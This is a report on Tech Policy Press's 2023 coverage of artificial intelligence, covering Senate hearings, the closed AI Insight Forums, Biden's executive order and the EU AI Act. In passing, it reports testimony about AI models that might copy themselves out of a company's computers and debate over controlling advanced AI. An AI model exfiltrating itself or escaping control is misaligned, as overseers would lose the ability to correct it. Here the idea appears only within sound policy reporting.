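# How Tech Policy Press covered artificial intelligence in 2023

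## What is Tech Policy Press, and how did it come to cover AI?

Tech Policy Press is a US nonprofit publication on technology and democracy. Its editor, Justin Hendrix, and its board chair, Bryan Jones, founded it, and it has used its present name since 2020. It publishes reporting, analysis and opinion, much of it by outside contributors, along with transcripts of public hearings and a podcast. In its first two years it wrote mostly about social media platforms, disinformation and surveillance. In 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, artificial intelligence became a main focus of its coverage. It transcribed Senate hearings, kept a running record of closed meetings on AI hosted by senators, and analysed new rules in the United States and the European Union. It also ran essays on whether talk of human extinction distracts from the harm AI already causes.

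### Founding and aims

The nonprofit behind Tech Policy Press is slightly older than the publication. It dates from 2019 and is based in Austin, Texas, according to Intellispect, a website that reproduces the tax filings of US nonprofits. It is still registered as Protego Press, the name of the venture's earlier form. It is a 501(c)(3) organisation, a US tax category for charities, which means that donors can deduct their gifts and the organisation may not campaign for or against candidates for office. Most of the first money came from Hendrix and Jones, with small donations from individuals.

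Hendrix came from the business side of publishing. He spent more than a decade at *The Economist*, including as vice president for business development and innovation, according to *Justin Hendrix*, a short profile on Just Security, the New York University law site to which he contributes. He then became executive director of NYC Media Lab, a partnership of universities and media companies in New York. There he worked with faculty at five universities on a course called "Tech, Media & Democracy", and that work settled what he wanted to do with the rest of his career, according to *Justin Hendrix*, a speaker's biography from Digital Content Next, a trade association of publishers.

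In November 2026, the outlet's "about" page said it aimed to "advance a pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy". *Top 25 Most Read Pieces on Tech Policy Press in 2023* (Hendrix, Lennett and colleagues, 2023) used almost the same words at the end of 2023. The mission statement in the 2023 tax filing is drier and refers to "rigorous discussion" where technology, public policy and the law meet. Both descriptions fit what the outlet published, but the first is more informative for a reader of its AI coverage because it shows that the outlet had a cause, democracy. The stated aim does not commit the outlet to a view on how dangerous AI might become.

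### How it worked in 2023

The outlet hired its first staff in 2023. Ben Lennett, a researcher on digital platforms, became managing editor in March. Gabby Miller, a former reporting fellow at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, joined as staff writer, and Prithvi Iyer joined as program manager. Those three and Hendrix signed the year-end list, but the organisation reported only three employees to the tax authorities, so some of the work was presumably done on contract. Its largest expense that year was outside services other than accounting, at $225,837 of the $512,066 it spent, which also suggests contract work.

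With this small team, Tech Policy Press published more than 500 articles and podcasts, or about ten a week. This was possible because more than 200 outside writers contributed during the year, bringing the total since its founding to over 500. They included academics, lawyers, campaigners and former officials. *Top 30 Most Read Pieces on Tech Policy Press in 2025* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025) describes the contributors as volunteers. Some came through standing arrangements with other organizations. For example, *The Aspen Tech Policy Hub Announces Partnership with Tech Policy Press* (Hendrix, 2021) announced in August 2021 that the Hub's trainees would supply original articles every month.

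The podcast, which began as *The Sunday Show*, ran to 54 episodes in 2021 and almost 100 in 2022. Hendrix conducts most of the interviews, and the outlet often publishes a lightly edited transcript as an article. It also sends out a newsletter. In 2023, the outlet redesigned its site and started a fellowship program.

The organisation is much bigger now. It published more than 1,100 posts in 2025, about twice as many as in 2023. In November 2026, Hendrix was still in charge, with Solana Larsen as managing editor and Ramsha Jahangir as deputy editor. The staff list that month did not include any of the three people hired in 2023.

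### Who paid for it

The outlet discloses its funders by year on the same page. Most are US foundations. The funders also include Reset.tech, a nonprofit that works on the regulation of digital platforms, and DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes with Google.

| Year | Support disclosed as of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Omidyar Network, for research on encrypted messaging apps; Knight Foundation; a Democracy Fellowship for Hendrix at the Emerson Collective |
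| 2023 | Reset.tech |
| 2024 | Reset.tech; MacArthur Foundation; Knight Foundation; Ford Foundation; Silicon Valley Community Foundation; a donation from DuckDuckGo |
| 2025 | Reset.tech; MacArthur Foundation; Knight Foundation; Ford Foundation; Omidyar Network; a donation from DuckDuckGo |

In 2023, Tech Policy Press had revenue of $500,345, all from gifts and grants. The list of funders gives no amounts, so it is unclear how heavily the outlet depended that year on Reset.tech, the only new funder named.

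Under its published policy, the outlet keeps full authority over what it publishes and makes editorial decisions without regard to donor support. Accepting a grant does not imply endorsement of the donor, and opinions are those of the writers, not necessarily those of the publication, its board or its editors. The outlet acknowledges that it occasionally publishes people whose organisations share its funders, and maintains that it decides on those pieces independently. Readers cannot check this from outside. The disclosure is still useful because a handful of foundations pay for much of the research and advocacy on technology policy in the United States, and a writer who argues for a rule in the outlet may well be paid from the same source as its editors.

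### What it covered before ChatGPT

Facebook was Tech Policy Press's main subject in 2021. The outlet published 330 posts by 120 guest contributors that year, and Hendrix (2021) selected fifty of them in *Top 50 Contributor Posts of 2021*. Eleven of the fifty titles name Facebook and four name AI, one of them only because it is about Clearview AI, a company that sells facial recognition to the police. Other pieces covered encryption, privacy law, vaccine misinformation and the removal of Donald Trump from social media after the attack on the US Capitol. The podcast covered similar subjects. In the ten most popular episodes, listed in *Top 10 Tech Policy Press Podcasts of 2021* (Hendrix, 2021), AI came up mainly in connection with false news. One guest had written a book on how algorithms create and prevent false news, and one of its examples was GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT.

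In 2022 the main themes were Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. None of the twenty most played episodes in *The Top 20 Tech Policy Press Podcasts of 2022* (Hendrix, 2022) was about AI. But the most read guest article in *Top 20 Tech Policy Press Contributor Posts for 2022* (Hendrix, 2022) was an essay on AI by Emily Tucker, who directs the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law. Tucker explained why the center, which studies the damage that digital technologies do, had stopped using the terms "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "AI". The eighth most read was by Giada Pistilli, an ethicist at the AI company Hugging Face. It responded to a Google engineer who had announced in June 2022 that he might be talking to a conscious being when he used one of the company's language models.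 Pistilli argued that debates about machine consciousness distract from the ethical and social questions that existing systems already pose. In 2023 other contributors made much the same complaint about debates over human extinction.

The outlet had also begun to follow AI policy in some detail. In October 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 73-page document of non-binding principles. A week later Hendrix (2022), in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, interviewed Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped to write it as a White House adviser, and Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The Blueprint has five principles:

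- People should have protection from unsafe or ineffective automated systems.
- Algorithms should not discriminate against them.
- They should have protection from abusive data practices and unchecked surveillance.
- They should know when a system is in use and understand how it makes decisions about them.
- They should be able to opt out and, where appropriate, reach a human being.

These principles address what writers on AI policy call present harms, meaning damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. Venkatasubramanian thought that federal agencies understood the problems of hiring software fairly well. He was more worried about police investigations, where officers use tools such as programs that separate mixed samples of DNA. Much of that work never reaches a courtroom, so it doesn't get the scrutiny that trial evidence would. Engler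 pointed out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency against discrimination at work, can act against an employer that uses a biased hiring algorithm but has no power over the company that sold it.

Venkatasubramanian also said he used the term "automated systems" on purpose, because what people meant by AI in October 2022 could change by November. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year.

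### Was there a turn to AI?

The year-end lists suggest a sharp change in what people read. Of the 25 most read pieces of 2023, 14 have AI or ChatGPT in the title. The first was a lawyers' guide to the business risks of chatbots, and the second was Miller's page on the closed Senate meetings. The earlier lists were compiled differently. The 2022 list covers only guest posts, and the editor chose the 2021 list regardless of readership. Without the pieces that Hendrix or Miller wrote or co-wrote, the 2023 list has 18 pieces, and ten of them name AI or ChatGPT in the title, compared with two articles on AI among the 20 on the 2022 list.

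Tech Policy Press keeps an index of its posts for search engines, roughly in order of publication, and a hand count of the web addresses in it gives an idea of what the outlet published. Of the 364 addresses from mid-March to mid-December 2023, 111 (30 per cent) mention AI, chatbots or language models. The share rose from 23 per cent in the period up to late June (28 of 120) to 36 per cent from about the beginning of October (44 of 122). An address is a crude guide to an article's content, and some essays on AI have titles that do not mention it. There is no matching count for 2021 or 2022, so the size of the change from one year to the next can only be estimated from the lists and from examples.

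Tech Policy Press gave AI a larger share of its coverage in 2023, but it had written about AI before and did not drop its older subjects, such as online child safety, encryption and the Digital Services Act. Even in the last months of the year, when the White House and the EU were both settling their rules on AI, roughly two-thirds of its posts were about something else. One of the year's most read pieces was a long technical study of the security of messaging apps, probably a result of the Omidyar grant. Writers who had spent years covering platforms and police surveillance were used to asking who a technology harms and who profits from it, and they asked the same questions about ChatGPT.

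### The year 2023

Much of the year's argument over AI was about whether present harms or existential risk deserved more attention. Existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Legislators also faced a more technical problem, which was how to regulate foundation models. These are large AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, that are trained on broad data and can serve many uses. The term in the EU AI Act is "general-purpose AI model". Rules written for a single use, such as hiring or credit, do not easily fit a model that can be used for both.

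How the year looked depended on where one stood. Hart, Lau and Patlan (2023), in *2023 US Tech Policy Year in Review*, wrote for the outlet as consultants to foundations and nonprofits, and they called AI the leading topic of the year in technology policy. Their ten highlights are all acts of the US government or Congress, apart from a set of company pledges, which they place in June although the companies made them in July. They mention existential risk in passing but leave out the two public appeals that did most to make it news. GZERO Media's *2023* (2023), a review for general readers, does include the first of these, the open letter of March, but describes it as a call to pause all AI development. The signatories asked for something narrower. The main events ran as follows:

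- March: AI researchers and executives call in an open letter for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- April: The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, asks the public how to hold AI systems to account.
- 16 May: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testifies before a Senate subcommittee.
- 30 May: AI scientists and company heads sign a one-sentence statement that puts the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.
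- 14 June: The European Parliament adopts its position on the AI Act, ahead of closed negotiations with the EU's member states.
- 21 June: Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, presents a framework for AI legislation and announces the AI Insight Forums.
- 21 July: Seven AI companies make voluntary safety pledges at the White House.
- 13 September: Schumer and three other senators host the first of nine closed Insight Forums, which continue until December.
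- 30 October: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- 1 November: The British government opens an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.
- 17 November: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days.
- 8 December: EU negotiators reach a political deal on the AI Act.

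## How did it record what the US Senate heard about AI?

In 2023 senators heard about AI at public hearings and at Schumer's closed AI Insight Forums. Tech Policy Press published transcripts of hearings. The forums had no official transcript and admitted no reporters, so the outlet reconstructed what happened from documents and attendees.

### The hearing of 16 May

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law heard three witnesses on 16 May: Sam Altman of OpenAI, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticizing current AI methods. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened by playing a short speech written by ChatGPT and spoken in an imitation of his voice.

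Hendrix (2023) posted *Transcript*, a rush transcript of the hearing, the same day. A rush transcript is published before anyone has fully checked it against the recording, and a note at the top told readers to confirm quotes against the video. Senator Christopher Coons of Delaware appears as a senator from Connecticut, the atom bomb is the "Adam Bomb", and Altman's remark about models that might copy themselves out of a company's computers contains the phrase "sell the exfiltrate". A missing "not" would be harder to notice than these errors. The official print, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), came out the following year, so a same-day text was useful to people who wanted to quote the hearing while the argument was still going on.

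All three witnesses wanted Congress to act. They differed on what should bring an AI system under the law.

Altman thought regulation should depend on how capable a model is. When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific rules, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capability and could take the licence away. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can replicate itself. Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked what the threshold for a licence should be. Altman said that the amount of computing power would be the easiest measure, but a list of capabilities would be more accurate, and suggested including the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents. He told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that the licence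 was meant for later systems, on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), rather than for what existing models could do. AGI is a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of the mental work people do.

Marcus was more concerned with how many people a product reaches. Before a company offers something to a hundred million people, he told Kennedy, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". He proposed a review modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's, in which the developer would have to show that the benefits outweigh the harms and outside scientists would judge the case. An agency would monitor products after release and could recall them. Under his proposal, a new mass-market chatbot would have needed a review in 2023, whereas Altman's licence was aimed at models that did not yet exist. Marcus also wanted a cabinet-level body for AI, public money for safety research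 and, eventually, an international agency.

Montgomery wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach IBM calls "precision regulation". The riskiest uses would get the strictest rules, companies would have to assess their impact, and people would have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the country should have an agency for the technology. "I don't think so," Montgomery said, though some tools might need a licence. She thought existing regulators could act in their own fields and did not want to delay them. Coons replied that those regulators were short of money and legal powers. Hirono said foundation models make this kind of regulation difficult because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud.

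### Analysis, and a second hearing

The day after the hearing, the outlet published an analysis by an outside contributor, a doctoral student at George Washington University who studies transparency laws. Meehan (2023), in *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability*, noted that senators and witnesses had suggested a range of rules, such as licences and tests, but that only transparency seemed to appeal to everyone. Meehan was doubtful about it because people often don't know what information they want, or lack the background to use it, and companies can bury the important details in fine print. The word also covers several kinds of disclosure, about how a system works and who governs it, what data go in and come out, and what effects it has. Meehan wanted a funded agency with independent researchers as auditors and the power to fine both companies and the individuals who run them.

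Meehan also suspected that Altman wanted to shape the rules in OpenAI's favour, since large firms can afford to comply and small rivals often cannot. Altman had partly answered this at the hearing by saying that new rules should not stop start-ups, individual researchers or open-source projects. That would help small companies, but not a challenger large enough to need the licence. MediaWell, a website of the Social Science Research Council, listed the essay a week later.

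On 12 September the same subcommittee heard Microsoft president Brad Smith, William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, published a "lightly edited" text the next day, with an introduction summarising each witness's position. By then Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, had drafted a framework that included licences for high-risk AI development, an independent oversight body and legal liability for companies. Smith supported licences and an agency, and asked for emergency brakes on AI that controls such things as power grids. Dally called uncontrollable AGI "science fiction" and said that no country or company controls a choke point in AI development. In an argument close to Meehan's, Hartzog called audits, assessments and certifications "half measures"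 because companies turn them into box-ticking.

Miller's introduction presented Hartzog as a counterpart to the "industry-led approach to AI policy-making". The May transcript had come with no such guidance for readers. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), a study of the subcommittee's six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, supports the description. Leach counted 21 witnesses over about 15 hours and found that they overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Of the six witnesses in May and September, four worked for technology companies and Marcus had founded AI companies. Leach, who is openly critical of the industry, also interprets its accounts of AI as having made some kinds of regulation look infeasible or even anti-American.

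The transcripts became more useful as the companies' positions changed. In May 2025 Altman and Smith, who had both asked for licences in 2023, appeared together before the Senate Commerce Committee. Lima-Strong (2025) reported for the outlet in *Transcript* that they and two other executives now urged a hands-off approach. Readers can compare the testimony from the two years, but they can't do the same with what executives told senators at the forums.

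### The tracker

Schumer had said in June that committee hearings alone were not enough for a technology moving this fast. Eight days after the first forum, Tech Policy Press published *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running page on the series. Miller updated it until 8 December, two days after the last forum. Its stated purpose was to understand which people, organisations and ideas were influencing lawmakers.

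For most forums, Miller listed the participants and their employers, the senators who attended and the subjects discussed. She linked to press coverage and documents, including participants' written statements, and asked attendees to get in touch. The entry on the first forum relies mostly on official statements, remarks to reporters and leaks. From the second forum onwards, Miller had interviews and emailed comments from attendees.

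The outlet's coverage sometimes gave a different picture from the senators' own. Before the seventh forum, on 29 November, Todd Young of Indiana, one of the hosts, said he was "frankly a little surprised" by how little disagreement there had been, though he expected labour issues to be an exception. Miller reported a dispute at that day's session between the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which wanted a federal right in a person's voice and likeness, and the Motion Picture Association, which wanted narrower rules on free-speech grounds. At the fourth forum, the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI described how Ukraine used its software to identify Russian soldiers. A labour leader answered that such tools are also used to watch workers and identify protesters. Several people told the outlet that the Clearview executive got a notable amount of speaking time.

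| Forum | Date | Subject | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Opening session | 22 |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses | 16 |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 |
| 8 | 6 December | Risk and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 |
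| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 |

In total, 163 people filled the 165 places because two of them attended two forums each. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, attended the first and ninth, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, attended the second and eighth.

After six forums, Miller counted 108 participants, including 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. The balance varied widely between forums. About 60 per cent of those at the first were well-known figures from large technology companies, including Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Five of the 15 people at the workforce forum came from unions. The ninth, which Miller thought perhaps the least balanced of all, included two civil liberties groups and one union, but the participants were mostly technology and defence companies.

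Miller's counts of participants rest on loose categories. The November count put unions, civil rights groups and think tanks of the left and right together as civil society, though people in that group could want opposite things. At the elections forum, Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law called for new federal law against AI-assisted voter suppression, while Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that existing laws already cover some of it. Miller seems to have used a narrower definition for the ninth forum, since the participants also included people from two defence think tanks. The breakdown for the fourth forum accounts for only 14 of its 16 participants. The lists of names are more dependable than the totals, and readers can use them to sort the participants themselves.

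### Forum eight

The eighth forum met on the morning of 6 December to discuss "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The first hour was for risks and the second for solutions. Miller recorded only two senators besides the hosts attending any part of it, compared with more than 65 at the first forum. The 17 participants included Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, two computer scientists who had signed the March letter calling for a pause. Anthropic, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz each sent someone.

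Schumer began by asking each participant for their p(doom) and "p(hope)" for AGI, in thirty seconds or less. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe, and p(hope) is its optimistic counterpart. P(doom) had been slang among people who worry about AI, and some participants found it "surreal" to hear it in the Senate.

Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, gave a figure "somewhere in the double digits". He told the outlet that he didn't think the exact number mattered. He considered the odds of a coin flip (one in two), two heads in a row (one in four) and a round of Russian roulette (one in six) all unacceptable.

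Russell refused to treat it as a forecast, because people were deciding what would happen. "We're not just trying to predict the weather here," he said. If the outcome depends on what governments and companies do, giving a single probability obscures the choice that senators were there to consider. Someone who accepts this can still give a number, as Bourgon did, by guessing what people will choose.

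Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, put the risk from AGI in the same range as other hypothetical and unproven dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. Unlike the black hole, however, AGI was something several companies were trying to build. Okezue Bell, president of an organisation called Fidutam, questioned the choice of subject and wanted attention to go to discrimination and disinformation, which might "snowball" into much larger dangers. Bell said that many in the room saw work on near-term harms as a way to prevent long-term ones, and that people argued less about whether AGI was possible than about whether it should be the main worry.

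Russell also said that several people had answered zero, and that they were "almost perfectly" the people with a financial interest. This is hard to check because Miller did not report who said zero and quoted none of them. Even if Russell remembered correctly, the pattern has more than one explanation. Money may shape what people believe, as Russell thought, but people who see no danger in AI are also more likely to invest in it. His claim also doesn't mean that everyone with money at stake said zero. The participants from OpenAI and Anthropic had a great deal at stake, and the account doesn't give their answers.

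Participants also argued over whether alarm about AI is sincere or a way for companies such as OpenAI to win rules that keep competitors out. Attendees told the outlet that the group quickly rejected the second explanation. Russell complained that nobody had offered a way to control such systems, while many had said there was no risk.

The account depends on who agreed to talk. Miller quoted four of the 17 participants about the discussion, all from universities, think tanks or advocacy groups. They had reason to remember their own points best. Written statements are better evidence of what a person wanted to tell the Senate, but they do not record what people said aloud or how anyone replied.

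### The closed doors

Senator Elizabeth Warren attended the first forum and called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law. The rules didn't allow senators to ask questions, and some reporters dismissed the event as political theatre. Schumer defended the forums by saying they would "supercharge" the committees' work by building agreement first. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican who had expected a "nothingburger", said she had learned a lot.

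Miller thought the format let people speak more freely than they would at a hearing, but it also favored the most talkative guests, and with 16 people sharing two hours, some had no chance to speak again. The agreement it produced was also superficial. Schumer liked to recall that everyone at the first forum raised a hand when he asked if government should play a role in regulating AI. Montgomery would have raised hers too at the May hearing, even though she opposed a new agency.

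In December, Hendrix was a guest on a podcast that ridicules exaggerated claims about AI, hosted by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. In the episode, *Congressional 'AI' Hearings Say More about Lawmakers* (Bender and Hanna, 2023), Hendrix described Miller's reporting as "some of the only record we've got" of the forums and particularly regretted that the eighth had no transcript. Hendrix thought it right for lawmakers to ask big questions but agreed with the hosts that the "strange terminology" of p(doom) was not much help. In Hendrix's opinion, a Senate homeland security hearing on the philosophy of AI had done better by looking at problems such as labour.

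Hendrix's main complaint was about priorities. Schumer had called innovation the "North Star" of the forums, and Hendrix thought this meant a fairer democracy was bound to come second. Congress was considering "exotic problems like p(doom)" when it had still not passed a basic privacy law. Hendrix also found it odd that Schumer had publicly welcomed Altman's return to OpenAI in November, when few outsiders knew why the board had dismissed him. Hendrix mistakenly placed Altman's Senate testimony in the autumn, but the public hearing was in May.

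The episode also shows that people used the tracker, even when they disagreed with those it quoted. Bender read long passages of the forum eight entry on air and went through the table of participants, counting 55 people under "tech industry", with venture capital and defence listed separately. Bender was unimpressed by Russell's objection to Schumer's question because Russell still took the danger seriously.

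### The 2024 roadmap

In late November 2023 Schumer promised legislation in "months, not days, not years". In May 2024 the four senators published a 31-page set of recommendations. Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024) sorted these into funding, new laws and matters for further study in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*. The spending proposals were the most definite, and covered research across the government, advanced chips, a shared national computing resource for researchers, and the new US AI Safety Institute. The senators also supported a strong federal privacy law, which Hendrix had wanted, but on legislation they mostly encouraged committees to "consider" or "develop" bills.

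The senators returned to Schumer's question from the eighth forum but worded it more carefully. They noted that people do not agree on what AGI is, and asked committees to define it and assess how likely it is and how dangerous it would be. They also wanted a framework for deciding when a powerful AI system should be classified, as nuclear secrets are. They did not propose the new AI agency that Altman and Marcus had asked for a year earlier.

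In *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, published the next day, Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected 20 responses, at least eight of them from forum participants. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, wrote that a year of closed meetings had stripped out corporate accountability and the protection of rights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who also contributed to the Blueprint, compared the report to a student's recycled final paper. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the forums "a stalling tactic". Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, found the word "bias" only three times in the report.

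The headline is a fair summary of the 20 statements, most of which came from advocacy groups and academics. The article disclosed that one critic, Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, sat on the outlet's board. Miller and Hendrix also included people who liked the roadmap. Omaar welcomed its emphasis on innovation, and Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was glad that it avoided "scaremongering" and did not propose a single federal agency for AI. IBM's chief executive praised it too. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, criticised it from the opposite side to most of the other critics because he thought the senators had given too much weight to "apocalyptic risks".

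Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, blamed the closed meetings, which her organisation had objected to from early on. The result did not surprise her: "the powerful had their way, the public was ignored".

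## What did it publish on the US executive order and the EU AI Act?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act on 8 December. Tech Policy Press published only a handful of pieces on each in the last three months of the year. It covered the order in a staff news report, an opinion essay, an article by Hendrix on the Department of Homeland Security, and passages in monthly roundups by outside consultants. It covered the Act in two podcast interviews by Hendrix and an analysis by two employees of a law firm.

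### The order and its reception

The order mostly told federal agencies to use powers they already had. Its most specific demand on companies was that anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations tell the government about the training, the model's security and the results of safety tests. By most estimates, no model released by then had needed that much computing. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024), a summary for the legal site Lawfare, begins with the duty of large developers and cloud providers to share safety tests.

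The outlet's news report gave the order less prominence. *AI Orders and Summits and Forums, Oh My!* (Miller, 2023), published on 31 October, was a guide to the week's events that also covered the G7's voluntary code for AI developers and the British safety summit. Miller took her outline of the order from CNBC and its main points, including safety tests for models that might threaten national security, from MIT Technology Review. She did not mention the computing threshold. She quoted praise from Schumer, the National Science Foundation and Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, but quoted no opponents of the order. Reeve Givens liked its attention to places where AI was already in use, such as housing, schools and benefits offices.

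The outlet covered opponents of the executive order in its monthly roundups, written by two Freedman Consulting consultants who also helped write its review of the year. On 2 November, Patlan and Lau (2023) reported in *October 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* that civil society groups were largely positive but wanted more, including limits on police use of AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said the order "marks a retreat in U.S. leadership". A month later, Patlan and Lau (2023) added in *November 2023 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups were worried about competition, innovation and the short time allowed for public comment. They also described Hendrix's article, which the outlet shared with Just Security, as about the broad mandate the order gave to Homeland Security.

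The November roundup also covered the draft guidance that followed the order. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2023), the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, wanted agencies to use more AI and strengthen their oversight of it. Agencies began looking for chief AI officers, and Patlan and Lau gave a projection that filling all the posts would take more than 400 officials.

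### Would watermarks work?

The order required the Commerce Department to write guidance on labelling AI-made content, for example with watermarks. In *White House AI Executive Order Takes On Complexity of Content Integrity Issues*, an opinion essay of 1 November, DiResta and Willner (2023) supported watermarks but thought the White House expected too much of them. Renée DiResta was technical research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory. Dave Willner, a fellow at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, had recently left his job running trust and safety at OpenAI.

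Their main objection was that people who want to deceive will not label what they make. Anyone can run an open source image model and leave the watermark off. DiResta and Willner thought such models were behind much of the harm from generative AI, especially images of child sexual abuse and intimate images made without consent. If social media platforms rely on watermarks, an unmarked fake may look genuine. Some cameras and publishers attach proof of origin to real photographs, but older devices don't. People would therefore see AI images with and without watermarks alongside real images with and without proof of origin, and they could infer very little from a missing label.

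As evidence, the essay cited the war between Israel and Hamas, in which people had dismissed authentic pictures of atrocities because an AI detector wrongly flagged them as AI-generated. A week later, at the elections forum, Yaël Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League told Miller that Adobe had correctly labeled the AI-made images of the conflict it sold, but that the labels could not stop the harm once the images spread online.

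DiResta and Willner proposed teaching critical thinking as a remedy. They offered no evidence that this works, and their own example shows that people who learn to doubt what they see may also reject real pictures. The outlet disclosed that DiResta sat on its board, and the essay said that one of its authors had come from OpenAI, whose closed models compete with the open ones the essay criticised. Despite these interests, its point about open models holds, because users who control a model's code can remove its watermarking.

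The two also saw little hope that Congress would pass any AI regulation in the following year, and it passed no general AI law. In May 2025, the Take It Down Act addressed one harm they had named by making it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones.

### Exemptions for national security

Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, attended the fourth Insight Forum two days after Biden signed the order. She told Miller she had worried that the order would affect the discussion, but "it did not at all". She found most of the order very general, while people at the forum were making more concrete proposals. Participants also had little time to read the long document. Miller listed the order among the subjects discussed at the elections forum a week later.

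The order's exemptions came up at the ninth forum, which was on national security. The order called for guidance on how agencies use AI, but that guidance would not apply to national security systems, which a separate memorandum was to cover. In its written statement, the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, listed the exemptions that the Defense Department and intelligence agencies had under the order and an earlier law, the Advancing American AI Act. One concerned the inventories in which agencies disclose how they use AI. The American Civil Liberties Union objected to a "two-tiered approach", with strong safeguards for most of the government and wide exceptions for the agencies whose use of AI is hardest to see.

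Several groups also raised concerns about the exceptions in comments on the draft guidance, according to *December 2023 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2024), an extract from Tech Policy Press's roundup on the website of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US privacy group. Biden signed the separate memorandum in October 2024. It barred national security agencies from some uses of AI, but part of it was classified, so outsiders could not judge the whole.

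### After the revocation

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, which ended the reporting duty. Schumer had warned in Miller's report that executive orders are limited and that Congress needed to "augment, expand, and cement" this one with legislation, but Congress had not done so. The policy that replaced Biden's was closer to Cruz's criticism, which Miller's report did not include. The Trump administration rewrote the guidance to agencies in April 2025 but kept the chief AI officers.

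Trump's later orders dealt with different problems. One, in December 2025, aimed to limit state regulation of AI. Hendrix (2025), in *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order*, discussed it with Olivier Sylvain, a Fordham law professor who had written for the outlet that the order would fail in court. Another, in June 2026, concerned the most advanced models. CEI, a free-market think tank, welcomed that order's rejection of licences in *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, but saw hints of a growing government role in deciding which models count as "frontier".

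### The AI Act's risk tiers

For a podcast published on 1 October, Hendrix (2023), in *The EU AI Act Enters Final Negotiations*, interviewed Connor Dunlop, the European policy lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body. Dunlop had just published recommendations for the trilogue, the closed negotiation between the European Parliament, the Council of the EU and the European Commission over the final text. The Act is a product safety law, he explained, and it sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety or fundamental rights:

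- It prohibits some practices outright, such as social scoring.
- High-risk systems, in areas such as hiring, education and the courts, carry most of the duties.
- Low-risk systems have to meet some transparency requirements.
- The Act leaves most other systems alone.

Dunlop worried that companies would be able to excuse themselves from the rules for high-risk systems. Under the Commission's proposal of April 2021, a system used in a listed area was automatically high-risk, but Parliament and the Council both wanted an extra filter. One version exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, and another exempted systems that their developer or deployer did not think posed a substantial risk. In *EU AI Act Trilogues*, a report on the state of the talks, Amnesty International noted that a planned safeguard would require exceptions to appear in a public database, but it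 still expected some dangerous systems to escape scrutiny.

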